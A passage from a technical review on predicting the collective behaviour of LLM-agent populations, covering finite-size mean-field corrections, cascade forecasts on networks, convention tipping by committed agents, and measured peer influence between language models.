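| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.447 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.443 | 68 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.477 | about 12,000 |

The last column shows a failure that a small correction can't fix. If all the active agents drop the action before anyone copies it, no one is left to copy it from. This can't happen in the mean-field equation, where any positive share returns to 0.5. *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, by Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, gives an exact formula for the average time to such a loss in the same model, which epidemiologists use for infections. Starting from 10 active agents out of 20, the average is 68 time units, where one unit is the average time an agent keeps the action. After 1,000 units, the share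 of active agents in a population of 20 is almost certainly zero, rather than 0.45 or 0.5. The time to loss grows exponentially with population size, so a population of 50 would probably still be using the action. With 10 agents, loss is so frequent that the correction is barely better than the mean-field answer, even for the runs in which the action survives.

The problem disappears if agents sometimes start the action without copying it. *Size Expansions of Mean Field Approximation* (Gast, Bortolussi and Tribastone, 2018) solves a similar model, in which malware can also arrive from outside. For 10 machines, the mean-field estimate of the infected share was 0.618 and the corrected estimate was 0.6057, compared with an exact value of 0.6055.

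### The general method

Gast and Van Houdt (2017), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, extended this calculation to populations with many possible states. Their method requires that:

- each event changes the shares by an amount of order 1/N;
- the average rates of change are smooth functions of the shares;
- the mean-field equation has one outcome that it approaches exponentially fast from every starting point; and
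- the finite population has a single long-run distribution.

The worked example does not meet the third condition, because a population with no active agents stays that way instead of approaching 0.5. The population does have a single long-run distribution, but no agents are active in it, so the correction applies only until the last active agent becomes inactive.

With several states, the slope becomes a matrix A, which records how the rate of change of each share responds to every other share. The second derivatives form a table B, and a matrix Q records the noise that events add. The analyst first solves

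AW + WAᵀ + Q = 0

for the matrix W, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Dividing W by N gives the variances and covariances of the shares. The correction to share i is then Vᵢ/N, where

Vᵢ = −½ Σⱼ (A⁻¹)ᵢⱼ Σₖ Σₗ Bⱼ,ₖₗ Wₖₗ

In the worked example A = −1, B = −4 and Q = 1, so W = ½ and V = −1, as before. An extra term is needed if the rates depend on N. The mean-field error is O(1/N), so it shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N. If the rates are smooth enough, the corrected error is O(1/N²), so doubling the population cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half. The computing time depends on the number of states, not the number of agents, and a calculation with 500 states took less than a second.

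In one test, Gast and Van Houdt simulated a group of 10 servers that received jobs at 90% of its capacity. Each new job went to the less busy of two servers picked at random. The average queue was 2.80 jobs in simulation, 2.75 by the corrected formula and 2.35 by mean field. Under another scheme for sharing jobs, it was 2.30 in simulation, 2.29 by the corrected formula and 1.64 by mean field.

Agents built on language models often act simultaneously, in rounds. Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models*, derived the same kind of correction for that case. In their model of a computer virus among 10 machines, the mean-field estimate of the share of susceptible machines was 0.164 and the corrected estimate was 0.189, compared with 0.191 in simulation. They also found that it is better to correct the quantity of interest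 directly. In a network of ten sensors and five gateways, the simulated waiting time was almost 50% above the mean-field value. Calculating the waiting time from corrected shares still left a large gap, but correcting the waiting time itself closed most of it.

A 1/N² term can be added, but Gast, Bortolussi and Tribastone found that most of the improvement comes from the 1/N term, and that the second term can overshoot. In a simulation of 10 heavily loaded servers, with each job sent to the shortest of four queues, the average was 3.33 jobs. The mean-field estimate was 2.08, rising to 2.98 with the first correction and 3.87 with both.

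A correction that predicts the average well can also predict extremes poorly. In the group of 10 servers described above, about 3% of the simulated queues held seven or more jobs, but the first correction predicted a share that was zero to three decimal places. An operator worried about rare overloads should not rely on that correction.

### When every agent is different

The method so far assumes identical agents, or a few types with many members each. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (Allmeier and Gast, 2021) removes that restriction by giving each agent its own equations. These track the probability that agent k is in state s, rather than the share of agents in state s. For n agents with S states each, this takes nS equations instead of the Sⁿ needed for an exact solution.

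Allmeier and Gast derive the correction by imagining C identical copies of each agent. Existing theory gives a correction proportional to 1/C, which is accurate when C is large. The real population has C = 1, so it was not obvious that the formula would work. They proved that it does when the population contains many agents, even if no two are alike. With n agents, the error in the estimated probability that an agent is in a given state is O(1/n) under mean field and O(1/n²) after the correction.

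The main condition is that any particular pair of agents must interact at a rate of at most a fixed constant divided by n, the number of agents, so no pair can be much more closely linked than the rest. A coordinator that constantly messages all the other agents breaks this condition, as does a network in which each agent talks to the same three partners.

Allmeier and Gast tested the method on a cache, a small fast memory that holds a few of n files. Some files are much more popular than others, so each one needs its own equations. The exact answer is known for small caches, which let them measure the average error per file of each method:

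| Files | Mean field | Corrected | Simulation of 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0142 | 0.00197 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | 0.0074 | 0.00049 | 0.00043 |
| 30 | 0.0050 | 0.00022 | 0.00047 |
| 50 | 0.0031 | 0.00008 | 0.00055 |

With 30 or more files, the correction was more accurate than the simulation. It took at most 30 milliseconds, while the simulation took about five seconds.

They also tested the effect of ignoring differences between servers by replacing the servers' unequal speeds with the average. The error of this simplified model hardly fell as the number of servers grew, even with the 1/n correction. Correcting for population size therefore helps little if the model leaves out important differences between agents.

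With separate equations, the correction needs about (nS)² variables. Computing how the cache changed over time took 14 seconds for 100 files and several minutes for 200. Computing its long-run values took only 9 seconds for 1,000 files.

Allmeier and Gast's proof covers any fixed time but not the long run. *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) gives a long-run correction for the population's shares, under conditions on stability and on how far a change in one agent spreads. Ying also warns that accurate probabilities for single agents do not guarantee an accurate forecast for the group. For example, if 50 agents all copy one coin toss, each is active with probability 0.5, but the active share is always 0 or 1.

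### The older method from physics

These corrections are closely related to the system-size expansion, which the physicist Nico van Kampen developed for chemical reactions. It starts from the master equation, which describes how the probability of every possible state changes over time. *Physics of Agents* gives such an equation for AI agents with two opinions. Van Kampen split the number of molecules into N times the mean-field share plus √N times a random fluctuation, then expanded the equation in powers of 1/√N. The largest terms give the mean-field equation, the next give a bell curve around it, and later ones shift the average. Gast, Bortolussi and Tribastone report that the resulting equations for the average and covariance match their own, which they derived more rigorously and for any smooth quantity. The shift is typically about one molecule, according to *How accurate are the non-linear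 chemical Fokker-Planck and chemical Langevin equations?* (2011), and it was one agent in the worked example. The expansion also predicts whole distributions, but less reliably. Its higher terms can produce negative probabilities (*Regulation of stem cell dynamics through volume exclusion*, 2022), and it becomes inaccurate when the true average is far from the mean-field one (*Distribution approximations for the chemical master equation*, 2015).

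### Where the corrections break down

All these methods assume that the population stays near one mean-field path. If the population has several stable outcomes, the average over runs may match none of them. Gast, Latella and Massink tested a model in which random teams of three adopt their majority's opinion until everyone agrees. With 10 agents, the corrected forecast was better than the mean-field forecast but still far from the simulated average.

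The correction fails even more clearly in the naming game. If agents in full agreement never deviate, there is no noise at that point, so Q and the long-run correction are both zero. Yet small groups of GPT-4o agents often ended on the other word. The analyst needs the probability of each outcome in this case, which cannot be obtained from a small shift in the average.

Corrections can also fail when the mean-field equation cycles. Gast, Bortolussi and Tribastone built a malware model whose mean-field equation cycles forever. With 50 machines, the equation matched the simulated average until about time 1, and the corrections matched it until about time 1.2. After that, the simulated average levelled off, while the corrections swung ever more widely and became less accurate than the uncorrected equation.

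When the system returns to equilibrium slowly, the correction becomes too large to trust. If the spreading rate in the worked example is r instead of 2, the mean-field share is 1 − 1/r and the correction is −1/[(r − 1)N]. At r = 1.1 and 20 agents, the corrected share is 0.09 − 0.50 = −0.41, an impossible negative value. A correction as large as the original answer is a sign that the method does not apply. If deviations fade more slowly than exponentially, the error may shrink only as 1/√N, as Gast, Latella and Massink found in one example, and a 1/N term cannot then describe it.

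Long memory makes the list of states unmanageable. The equations require each agent's next step to depend only on its current state, so that state must include everything the agent remembers. The naming game has 1,365 possible memories, which is manageable if the agents are identical. If 20 agents all differ, the mean-field equations would have 27,300 variables and the correction about 745 million.

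### What language-model agents would require

Nobody appears to have published a 1/N correction for a population of language-model agents. The analysis by Flint and colleagues takes the limit of infinitely many agents. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) tested whether the spread between runs shrinks with population size. Theory predicts a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic plot, but the measured slope was −0.04 across populations of 5, 50 and 500. With only two runs at each size, this result is weak evidence for or against the prediction. Another setting gave −0.58, close to the predicted slope.

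In the majority game with a majority force of β = 2, the formula changes the group's state m by about −0.04/N, which is less than a thousandth for 50 agents. At β = 1.1 the change is about −11/N, or −0.2 for 50 agents, where the mean-field value of m is only 0.5. An operator would therefore gain more from measuring β precisely than from correcting the equation, unless β is close to 1.

For other tasks, an analyst would have to measure the response function closely enough to know its curvature, which takes many raw answers. Suppose the analyst collects 1,000 answers at each of three shares, 10 percentage points apart, and about half the answers favour each option. The standard error of the second derivative is then about 3.9, as large as the curvature in the worked example. Fitting a smooth curve to many shares, or reading the model's probabilities directly, takes far fewer answers.

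The noise also needs measuring, because the formulas assume that agents choose independently given the current shares. Copies of one model may break this assumption if they all misread the same document, and a 1/N correction will then be too small. One remedy is to calculate a forecast for each document and average the results.

Finally, the analyst would need to disturb a few agents and time the recovery, then compare the forecast with repeated runs. In the worked example with 20 agents, the correction is 0.05 and the share varies between runs by about 0.16. The correction would be twice the standard error of the average after about 40 independent runs. With 50 agents, this would take about 100 runs, because the correction shrinks faster than the variation between runs as the number of agents grows.

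## Predicting cascades and conventions on networks

The calculations so far work best when any agent can meet any other. Deployed agents more often have fixed contacts, such as the accounts they follow or the agents they report to, and some have many more contacts than others. An analyst can still predict how such a population will behave by testing a single agent, but the tests have to cover every number of contacts that occurs in the network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) showed this for cascades, in which an action spreads through a network from a few first adopters.

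### Measuring one agent at every degree

The action in their study was resharing a political post. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement, showed it the post, and stated that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. The agent answered yes or no, with no memory of earlier decisions and no other information about its peers. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model.

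For each combination of m and k, the researchers sent this prompt 200 times and recorded the share of yes answers. This share, f(m, k), is a response function that depends on the agent's degree. With 200 answers, its standard error is at most 0.035. They measured it at 147 degrees between 1 and 155, including every degree in their networks.

Earlier theories assumed the form of this response. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that an agent acts once a certain fraction of its contacts have acted. The Mistral agents followed neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts was more likely than not to share once about 6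 or 7 of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts reached that point at 12 to 18, a larger number but a much smaller fraction.

The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it too with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, the probability was at most 0.23.

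### From one decision to repeated exposure

An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares the post. The cascade calculation therefore needs the probability F(m, k) that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have. This is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, an agent with three contacts shared "Migration must be limited" with probability 0.20 when one of them had shared it. Suppose the probability were 0.50 when two had shared it and 0.90 when all three had.

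| Contacts that have shared | Probability of sharing at this exposure | Probability of having declined every time | Probability of having shared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.96 |

The outcome is the same as if each agent had drawn a hidden threshold at the start and shared the post once that many of its contacts had shared it. So the order in which agents decide does not affect who ends up sharing, and F never falls as m rises, even though f dipped slightly for some agents with many contacts. The next step relies on both properties.

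### Solving the cascade equation

Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, derived the average cascade size in Watts's model for any size of seed, the group of agents that act at the start. Their method calculates the probability q that an agent reached by following a random link ends up sharing.

The agent may be part of the seed, which has probability ρ₀. Otherwise its other k − 1 contacts have to persuade it, and each of them shares with the same probability q. This gives an equation with q on both sides:

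q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ wₖ Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) F(m, k)

Here B(m; n, q) is the binomial probability that exactly m of n contacts share, and wₖ is the probability that a random link leads to an agent of degree k. An agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten links, so wₖ equals k times the share pₖ of agents with that degree, divided by the average degree. Once q is known, the final share of agents that have shared the post is

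ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ pₖ Σₘ B(m; k, q) F(m, k)

As with the majority game, we can solve the first equation by feeding each answer back into the formula, this time starting from q = 0. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. An agent with three other contacts then shares with probability 3q² − 2q³. If the seed is 10% of the population, q goes from 0 to 0.100, 0.125 and 0.139, and settles at 0.167, so 22% of agents end up sharing. With a seed of 12%, q keeps rising until it reaches 1, so everyone shares. The tipping point is a seed of exactly one ninth, or about 11.1%.

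The equation assumes that agents never take back a share, that the degrees of linked agents are unrelated, and that the network is locally tree-like, meaning an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another.

### How well the forecasts matched

Baumann and Starnini compared the forecasts with live populations of 1,000 agents on three types of network. Two were random networks, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, favouring those that already had many contacts. Agents in this network averaged about six contacts, and a few, called hubs, had far more. For each post and network, the researchers ran 100 live cascades at each of up to 12 seed sizes.

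The forecasts that used f(m, k) closely matched the final sizes and tipping points. On the network with hubs, the predicted tipping point ranged from a seed of 4% for the gun post to 13% for "Migration must be stopped". On the sparsest network, only the gun post had a sudden jump. A seed of 1.6% reached 73% of the agents, because one sharing contact was often enough to make an agent share the post. The clearest discrepancy was the police post, which spread slightly earlier in the live populations than predicted.

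This agreement is not very surprising, because the live agents saw only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to exactly these. The drop in accuracy when the researchers left degree out of the forecasts is more informative.

The researchers tried two such shortcuts. The first averages the responses over all degrees, treating each as a function of the fraction m/k. The second gives every agent the response measured at 155 contacts, which imitates a test in one large group, and one can apply it either by fraction or by number. The table gives the average difference from the degree-resolved forecast, in percentage points of the population, for the best and worst of the four posts.

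| Network | Averaged over degrees | Measured at 155 contacts, applied by fraction | Measured at 155 contacts, applied by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average degree 2 | 1–18 | 6–60 | 8–63 |
| Random, average degree 5 | 4–11 | 18–58 | 26–66 |
| With hubs, average degree about 6 | 15–36 | 15–40 | 44–70 |

For agents with few contacts, the large-group response predicts too much sharing if applied by fraction and too little if applied by number. An agent with three contacts would share as soon as one of them had, because a third is far more than the fraction a hub needs. If the threshold is instead a number, about a dozen contacts must have shared, so the same agent would never share.

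The averaged response did worst on the network with hubs because it counted every degree equally. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of that population but had 94% of the weight in the average, so the forecast treated nearly everyone as a hub and predicted large cascades from seeds of 1% or less. Weighting each degree by its number of agents or links reduced the average error over all posts and networks from 14 points to 9 or 8, but no case had an error below about 3. On a network where all agents have the same degree, the averaged response is exact.

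### Why no correction factor repairs the average

Adjusting for how uneven the network is does not correct a forecast based on one average response, because even the direction of the error depends on the post. Forecasts using the averaged response usually overestimated the size of cascades, but for the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged response gave a probability of 0.45 where the measured value was 0.82, and the forecast missed a cascade that reached most of the population.

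The size of the error also depends on how often agents face each combination of m and k during a cascade. To a first approximation, the error is a weighted sum of the differences between the true and averaged F(m, k), with larger weights for combinations that agents face often. If F depends on degree equally strongly for two posts, the error will be larger for the post where this dependence occurs mainly in common combinations than for the one where it occurs mainly in rare ones. On the same network, the error per unit of degree dependence differed between posts by a factor of about two.

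The weights grow near a tipping point. If one additional active link activates g further links on average, those activate g² more, and the total effect is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). In the example with four contacts per agent, this multiplier is 1.5 for a seed of 5%, 4 for 10% and 14 for 11%, and it grows without bound as the seed approaches one ninth. A small error in the measured response can therefore reverse the forecast of whether a post spreads, so it makes sense to use extra queries on the combinations of m and k that occur near the tipping point.

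The full measurement took about two million queries per post. An agent with k contacts can see k different numbers of sharing contacts, so the number of queries grows with the square of the largest degree. For a single network, live runs may take fewer queries. An agent answers at most once for each of its contacts, so a cascade among 1,000 agents with five contacts each takes at most 5,000 queries, and two million queries are enough for at least 400 cascades. Measurement is worthwhile for comparing many networks or seeds, because solving the equation takes no further queries.

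Giving every agent the same degree saves queries. In a study of people, *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) measured responses to four peers and ran its main simulations on networks where everyone had four contacts. For networks with hubs, an analyst could measure responses at some degrees and interpolate between them, but nobody has shown that language models' responses are regular enough for this.

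### Conventions on networks

The cascade equation does not apply to the naming game, because agents in the game can switch words many times, whereas an agent in a cascade does nothing more once it has shared. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead simulated the game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using Flint and colleagues' stored policies for the same four models and eleven word pairs.

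They compared a well-mixed population with three networks. In the sparsest, every agent had exactly four randomly chosen contacts. In the second, contacts were spread nearly evenly, and agents had at least four and an average of 4.8. In the most uneven network, agents had at least four contacts and an average of 8.6, and hubs had up to 100.

Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents generally agreed fastest in well-mixed populations and slowest with four contacts each. The slowdown was largest when QwQ-32B agents chose between "she" and "he", which took 12.2 times as long with four contacts as in a well-mixed population. For another word pair, the factor was only 1.3. The effect shrank quickly with more contacts, and with 16 per agent, no QwQ-32B population took more than 1.8 times as long as a well-mixed one. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three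 word pairs the order was reversed.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. "She" won 95% of well-mixed runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more, but "he" won 71% of runs on the network with four contacts each, rising to 100% with 100,000 agents. The winner between "tall" and "short" changed in a similar way. The reversal became stronger in larger populations, so chance in small groups can't explain it. The well-mixed equation would therefore predict the wrong winner even for a very large population.

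### The reshuffled-network control

Sparse networks also helped Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old", which never reached agreement in large well-mixed populations. They agreed in every run on the sparsest network and on the nearly even one. The other pair on which Llama agents fail to settle is "more" and "less". On the sparsest network, they agreed on one of these words in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in no runs with larger populations.

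Unlike agents in a well-mixed population, agents on a sparse network have few contacts and keep meeting the same ones. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. Agreement on "young" or "old" then disappeared at every population size. The sparse network had therefore restored agreement through repeated contact, which lets neighbours' memories become similar, and not through the small number of contacts.

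Elsewhere, repeated contact tended to delay agreement. On the most uneven network, reshuffling sped up agreement in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair and slowed it in 3. It typically cut the time to agreement by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Small groups of neighbours seem to settle on a local word early and then keep using it when the rest of the population uses another.

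The control also shows when a simpler equation is enough. If agents have the same number of contacts and the links change quickly, the rate equation for a network reduces to the one for a well-mixed population. Simulation with the stored policies is safer when contacts persist.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A committed agent always uses the same word, whatever its partners do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the population abandon an established convention. Passaro and colleagues required this to happen in at least half of 200 runs. They started with 10,000 agents in full agreement and placed the committed ones at the hubs, at random, or among the agents with the fewest contacts. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

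| Network | Hubs | Random positions | Agents with the fewest contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uneven | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Nearly even | 6% | 13% | 15% |

The differences nearly vanish if one counts links instead of agents. On the most uneven network, the 2.5% of agents with the most contacts have 55 each, against an average of 8.6, so they account for 2.5% × 55/8.6, or 16%, of all link ends. The 35% with the fewest contacts have about four each and also account for roughly 16%. Each encounter uses a random link, so the committed agents fill about a sixth of the places in conversations in all three placements. On the nearly even network, the share of link ends is 13% both for randomly placed agents and for the 15% of agents with the fewest contacts. An operator could therefore use a group's share of the traffic as a first estimate of the risk it poses.

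That estimate would be very rough for any particular convention because thresholds vary widely around the medians. In a randomly seeded QwQ-32B population, switching between the words "gay" and "straight" required 99% of the agents to be committed to the new word in one direction and about 1% in the other. Some Llama conventions collapsed with no committed agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues had found similar asymmetries in well-mixed populations, where one change of convention took 3% of the agents and its reverse more than 63%. For comparison, they cite thresholds of 25% in coordination experiments with people and 10% to 40% in theoretical models.

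Tests on well-mixed populations can overstate how secure a convention is. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for replacing the stronger word fell from 29% in a well-mixed population to 13% on the network with four randomly chosen contacts per agent. It also fell for GPT-4o but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama, so the direction of the effect has to be checked for each model.

An attacker may also need fewer committed agents if they first move the population to a third convention. Flint and colleagues measured the critical mass for every pair in a set of eight conventions and looked for routes with one intermediate stop. Fewer than 10% of these routes required a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct change, but some of those allowed a change that no number of committed agents could achieve directly. Testing a convention against only its most obvious rival would miss these routes.

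Hubs have less influence if a network consists of modules with few links between them. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) reports that a cascade needs a smaller seed if it starts at hubs. But wherever it starts, it can't spread from one module to another without a minimum number of links between them.

### Memory, personas and message content

The formula for repeated exposure multiplies the probabilities of declining, which is correct only if each decision is independent of the earlier ones. An agent that remembers declining may decline again to stay consistent, or it may give in to repeated requests. In either case, the analyst has to measure the agent's response to each possible history, as in the naming game.

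A longer memory can also slow agreement on some networks and speed it up on others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash choose among ten letters, with three contacts each. On networks with short paths and little clustering, extending the memory from two encounters to ten increased the time to settle from 419 to 615 encounters. On more clustered networks, it cut the time from 926 to 190, but the agents settled into several groups with different letters. Neighbours still matched in about 89% of encounters, so an operator who monitored only how often pairs matched could miss the division.

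The response also depends on the agent's persona and the reliability of its peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked agents whether they accepted claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. To accept a plausible claim, agents needed support from 3 out of 10 peers if the peers were experts, and from more than 9 if they were unreliable. Agents with a sceptical persona never accepted the claim.

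Banerjee and Moghaddas tested 27 combinations of claim, source and persona, and found that adding up the three factors' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in the number of peers needed for Qwen2.5 3B, and 80% for Mistral 7B. If larger models behave similarly, an analyst could measure each factor separately instead of testing every combination. However, the prompts always described an agent's contacts as "out of ten", whatever their actual number, so this study could not detect the dependence on degree that Baumann and Starnini found.

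If agents can give up a belief, we also need to measure how likely they are to keep it when few of their contacts hold it. In the same study, populations of 30 agents that had agreed on a claim continued to hold it after the researchers removed the committed believers who had brought about the agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that the amount of peer disagreement needed to change an agent's answer from yes to no differed from the amount needed to change it from no to yes. The Gleeson–Cahalane equation covers neither case because it assumes that agents never give up a belief once they adopt it.

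Real messages also contain arguments, and Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that these can sway an agent more than the sender's identity. Counting how many of an agent's contacts have shared a message does not capture those arguments. If agents rewrite the message as they pass it on, the response measured for the original may no longer apply.

### Clustered and changing networks

Many teams of agents are clustered, meaning an agent's contacts are also in contact with one another. Clustering can help an action spread if agents need encouragement from several contacts, because neighbours then hear about it from the same contacts. For claims near the tipping point, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that an average of 67% of agents believed the claim in the end on clustered networks, compared with 43% on random networks with the same average degree. The cascade equation uses only the degrees, so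 it would predict almost the same result for both.

Forecasts can be accurate even on strongly clustered networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering* (Melnik, Hackett and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple check, which compares the average number of steps between two members of the network before and after the links are randomly rewired. The rewiring preserves each member's degree and how the degrees of linked members are related. Forecasts were accurate if the two averages differed by less than about a tenth of the average degree. A university's Facebook network passed easily despite strong clustering, since its average degree was 102 and rewiring only reduced the average from 2.77 steps to 2.66. The power grid of the western United States had little clustering but failed, because its average fell from 19.0 steps to 8.6.

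The check is less reliable if all members have the same threshold. The forecasts were then inaccurate even for the Facebook networks. Populations of copies of one model could have this problem. If the copies' response rises gradually with the number of contacts, their hidden thresholds are spread out and the check should still be useful. If it jumps from never to always at some number, the copies effectively all have the same threshold. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extended the equation to one family of clustered networks and derived a criterion for whether more clustering makes cascades larger or smaller.

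Networks also change as agents join, leave and find new partners. If these changes don't depend on what the agents share, an analyst can solve the equation again with the new degrees, as long as the measurements cover them. A new hub with 300 contacts would be outside the range that Baumann and Starnini measured. Prediction is harder if agents drop contacts who disagree with them, because the network then changes during the cascade, and the equation assumes that links stay fixed until the cascade ends.

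## Estimating who influences whom

The cascade and convention calculations used the same response function for every agent in a population. If the agents run on different models or have different instructions, the same message may change one agent's answer but not another's, so an analyst also needs to know who influences whom. The analyst can test agents in pairs, or record a whole population at work and fit the strength of influence to the records.

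### Measuring influence between two agents

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models: a small and a large version each of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models judged whether a comment was sarcastic, whether a statement was positive or negative, and whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no. The researchers paired the largest models from each family with one another and with copies of themselves, and paired large and small models within a family.

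Each test has two rounds. In the first, two models independently label the same text and briefly explain their choices. In the second, one model (the judge) sees its own label and explanation alongside an opposing label and explanation from the other model (the peer), then decides again. Because the models' answers are partly random, the researchers repeated each round ten times per text.

The influence score measures how far the judge's probabilities move towards the peer's label. Suppose a judge working alone calls a comment sarcastic in 2 of 10 runs. After reading a peer's case for "sarcastic", it does so in 7 of 10, a shift of 0.5. In another ten runs the peer argues for "literal", and the judge's share of literal answers rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a shift of 0.1. The comment's influence score is the sum, 0.6. If the judge always adopted the peer's label, the score would be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.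 Shifts away from the peer's label go into a separate backfiring score between 0 and −1.

### Why the listener mattered more than the speaker

Most influence scores were above 0.5, so a single opposing message often changed the judge's answer. A model's susceptibility is its average score as a judge, and its persuasiveness is its average score as a peer. Susceptibility varied more across models and tasks (standard deviation 0.19) than persuasiveness did (0.10), so an analyst who can measure only one should measure susceptibility.

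Being certain when working alone did not make a model less susceptible to influence. The large Gemma model gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but had a susceptibility of 0.89 on that task. The least consistent model, gpt-oss-20b, gave mixed answers on 58% of the texts and had the lowest susceptibility, 0.28. Across the four largest models and three tasks, certainty and susceptibility had a rank correlation of 0.61. One reason may be that a consistent answer is sometimes only a default. Gemma gave one particular label to 92% of the sarcasm texts every time, although the true labels were about evenly split.

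Judges moved away from the peer's view in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment. The large Qwen model did so most strongly. With Llama as its peer on the sarcasm task, it had an influence score of 0.13 and a backfiring score of −0.58.

"Backfiring" may be a misleading name for part of this effect. Suppose a judge working alone labels a comment sarcastic in half its runs. In the second round, its prompt shows its earlier answer, "literal", beside the peer's "sarcastic". If it repeats "literal" every time, its share of sarcastic answers falls from 0.5 to 0, which counts as backfiring. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76 and its backfiring score shrank to −0.03. Qwen seems to have been repeating its recorded answer more than reacting against Llama's.

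Mixing models lowered some scores and raised others. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b's score was 0.67 with a copy of itself as the peer and averaged 0.14 with other models. Llama's score rose with other models, from 0.51 to 0.58 on sarcasm and from 0.56 to 0.71 on sentiment.

These averages partly compare different texts, since two copies of a model can disagree only where that model gives mixed answers. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison, using only texts where both models gave mixed answers. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b then scored 0.14 to 0.21 with other models, still far below 0.67. On sentiment, it scored 0.68 to 0.80 with them, about the same as its 0.79 with a copy of itself. Llama's increase on sentiment grew, with scores of 0.81 to 0.91.

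A model's size was also a poor predictor of how persuasive it was. When a small and a large model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, but the small Qwen model was less persuasive.

The explanations affected influence more than which model gave them. Those from gpt-oss-20b averaged 23 words, compared with 7 from Llama. When the researchers swapped the two models' labels and explanations, so that each judge saw its own reasoning as the peer's, gpt-oss-20b's influence score as a judge rose from 0.11 to 0.39 and Llama's fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Removing all explanations raised Qwen's score from 0.13 to 0.53 when Llama was its peer. An influence score therefore applies to two models with a particular prompt and task, and an operator who changes the prompt should measure it again.

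### A model for whole populations

A pair score describes one message to one listener. In a population, each agent hears from several others, replies, and hears from them again. *Physics of Agents*, by El and colleagues, fits one rule for these repeated exchanges to records of 9,600 simulated communities. The communities cover every combination of four small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), 60 questions and 10 networks, with four runs of each combination.

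Each community had 32 agents, with about 3.5 contacts each on the random networks. On 20 questions, the agents agreed or disagreed with a political statement, and each had a different person's profile. On the other 40, they chose between two answers to a competition maths problem, and each had the worked solution to a different problem. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' first answers varied, so the results provide little evidence about questions with an obvious answer.

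Every tie was friendly or unfriendly. Each agent received its messages under two headings, for sources it tended to agree with and sources it tended to disagree with. In each of eight rounds, all the agents read the latest messages, answered without reasoning first, and wrote two sentences supporting their answer. The researchers sampled each answer five times and took the majority to reduce noise.

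The rule starts from an energy function, which measures how much tension a pattern of opinions contains. Let sᵢ be +1 or −1 for agent i's opinion, and let Jᵢⱼ be +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly tie and 0 for no tie. The number gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

The factor ½ corrects for the double sum counting each pair twice. A pair of friendly agents contributes −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they disagree, and these signs are reversed for unfriendly agents. An opinion that matches the agent's leaning also lowers the energy.

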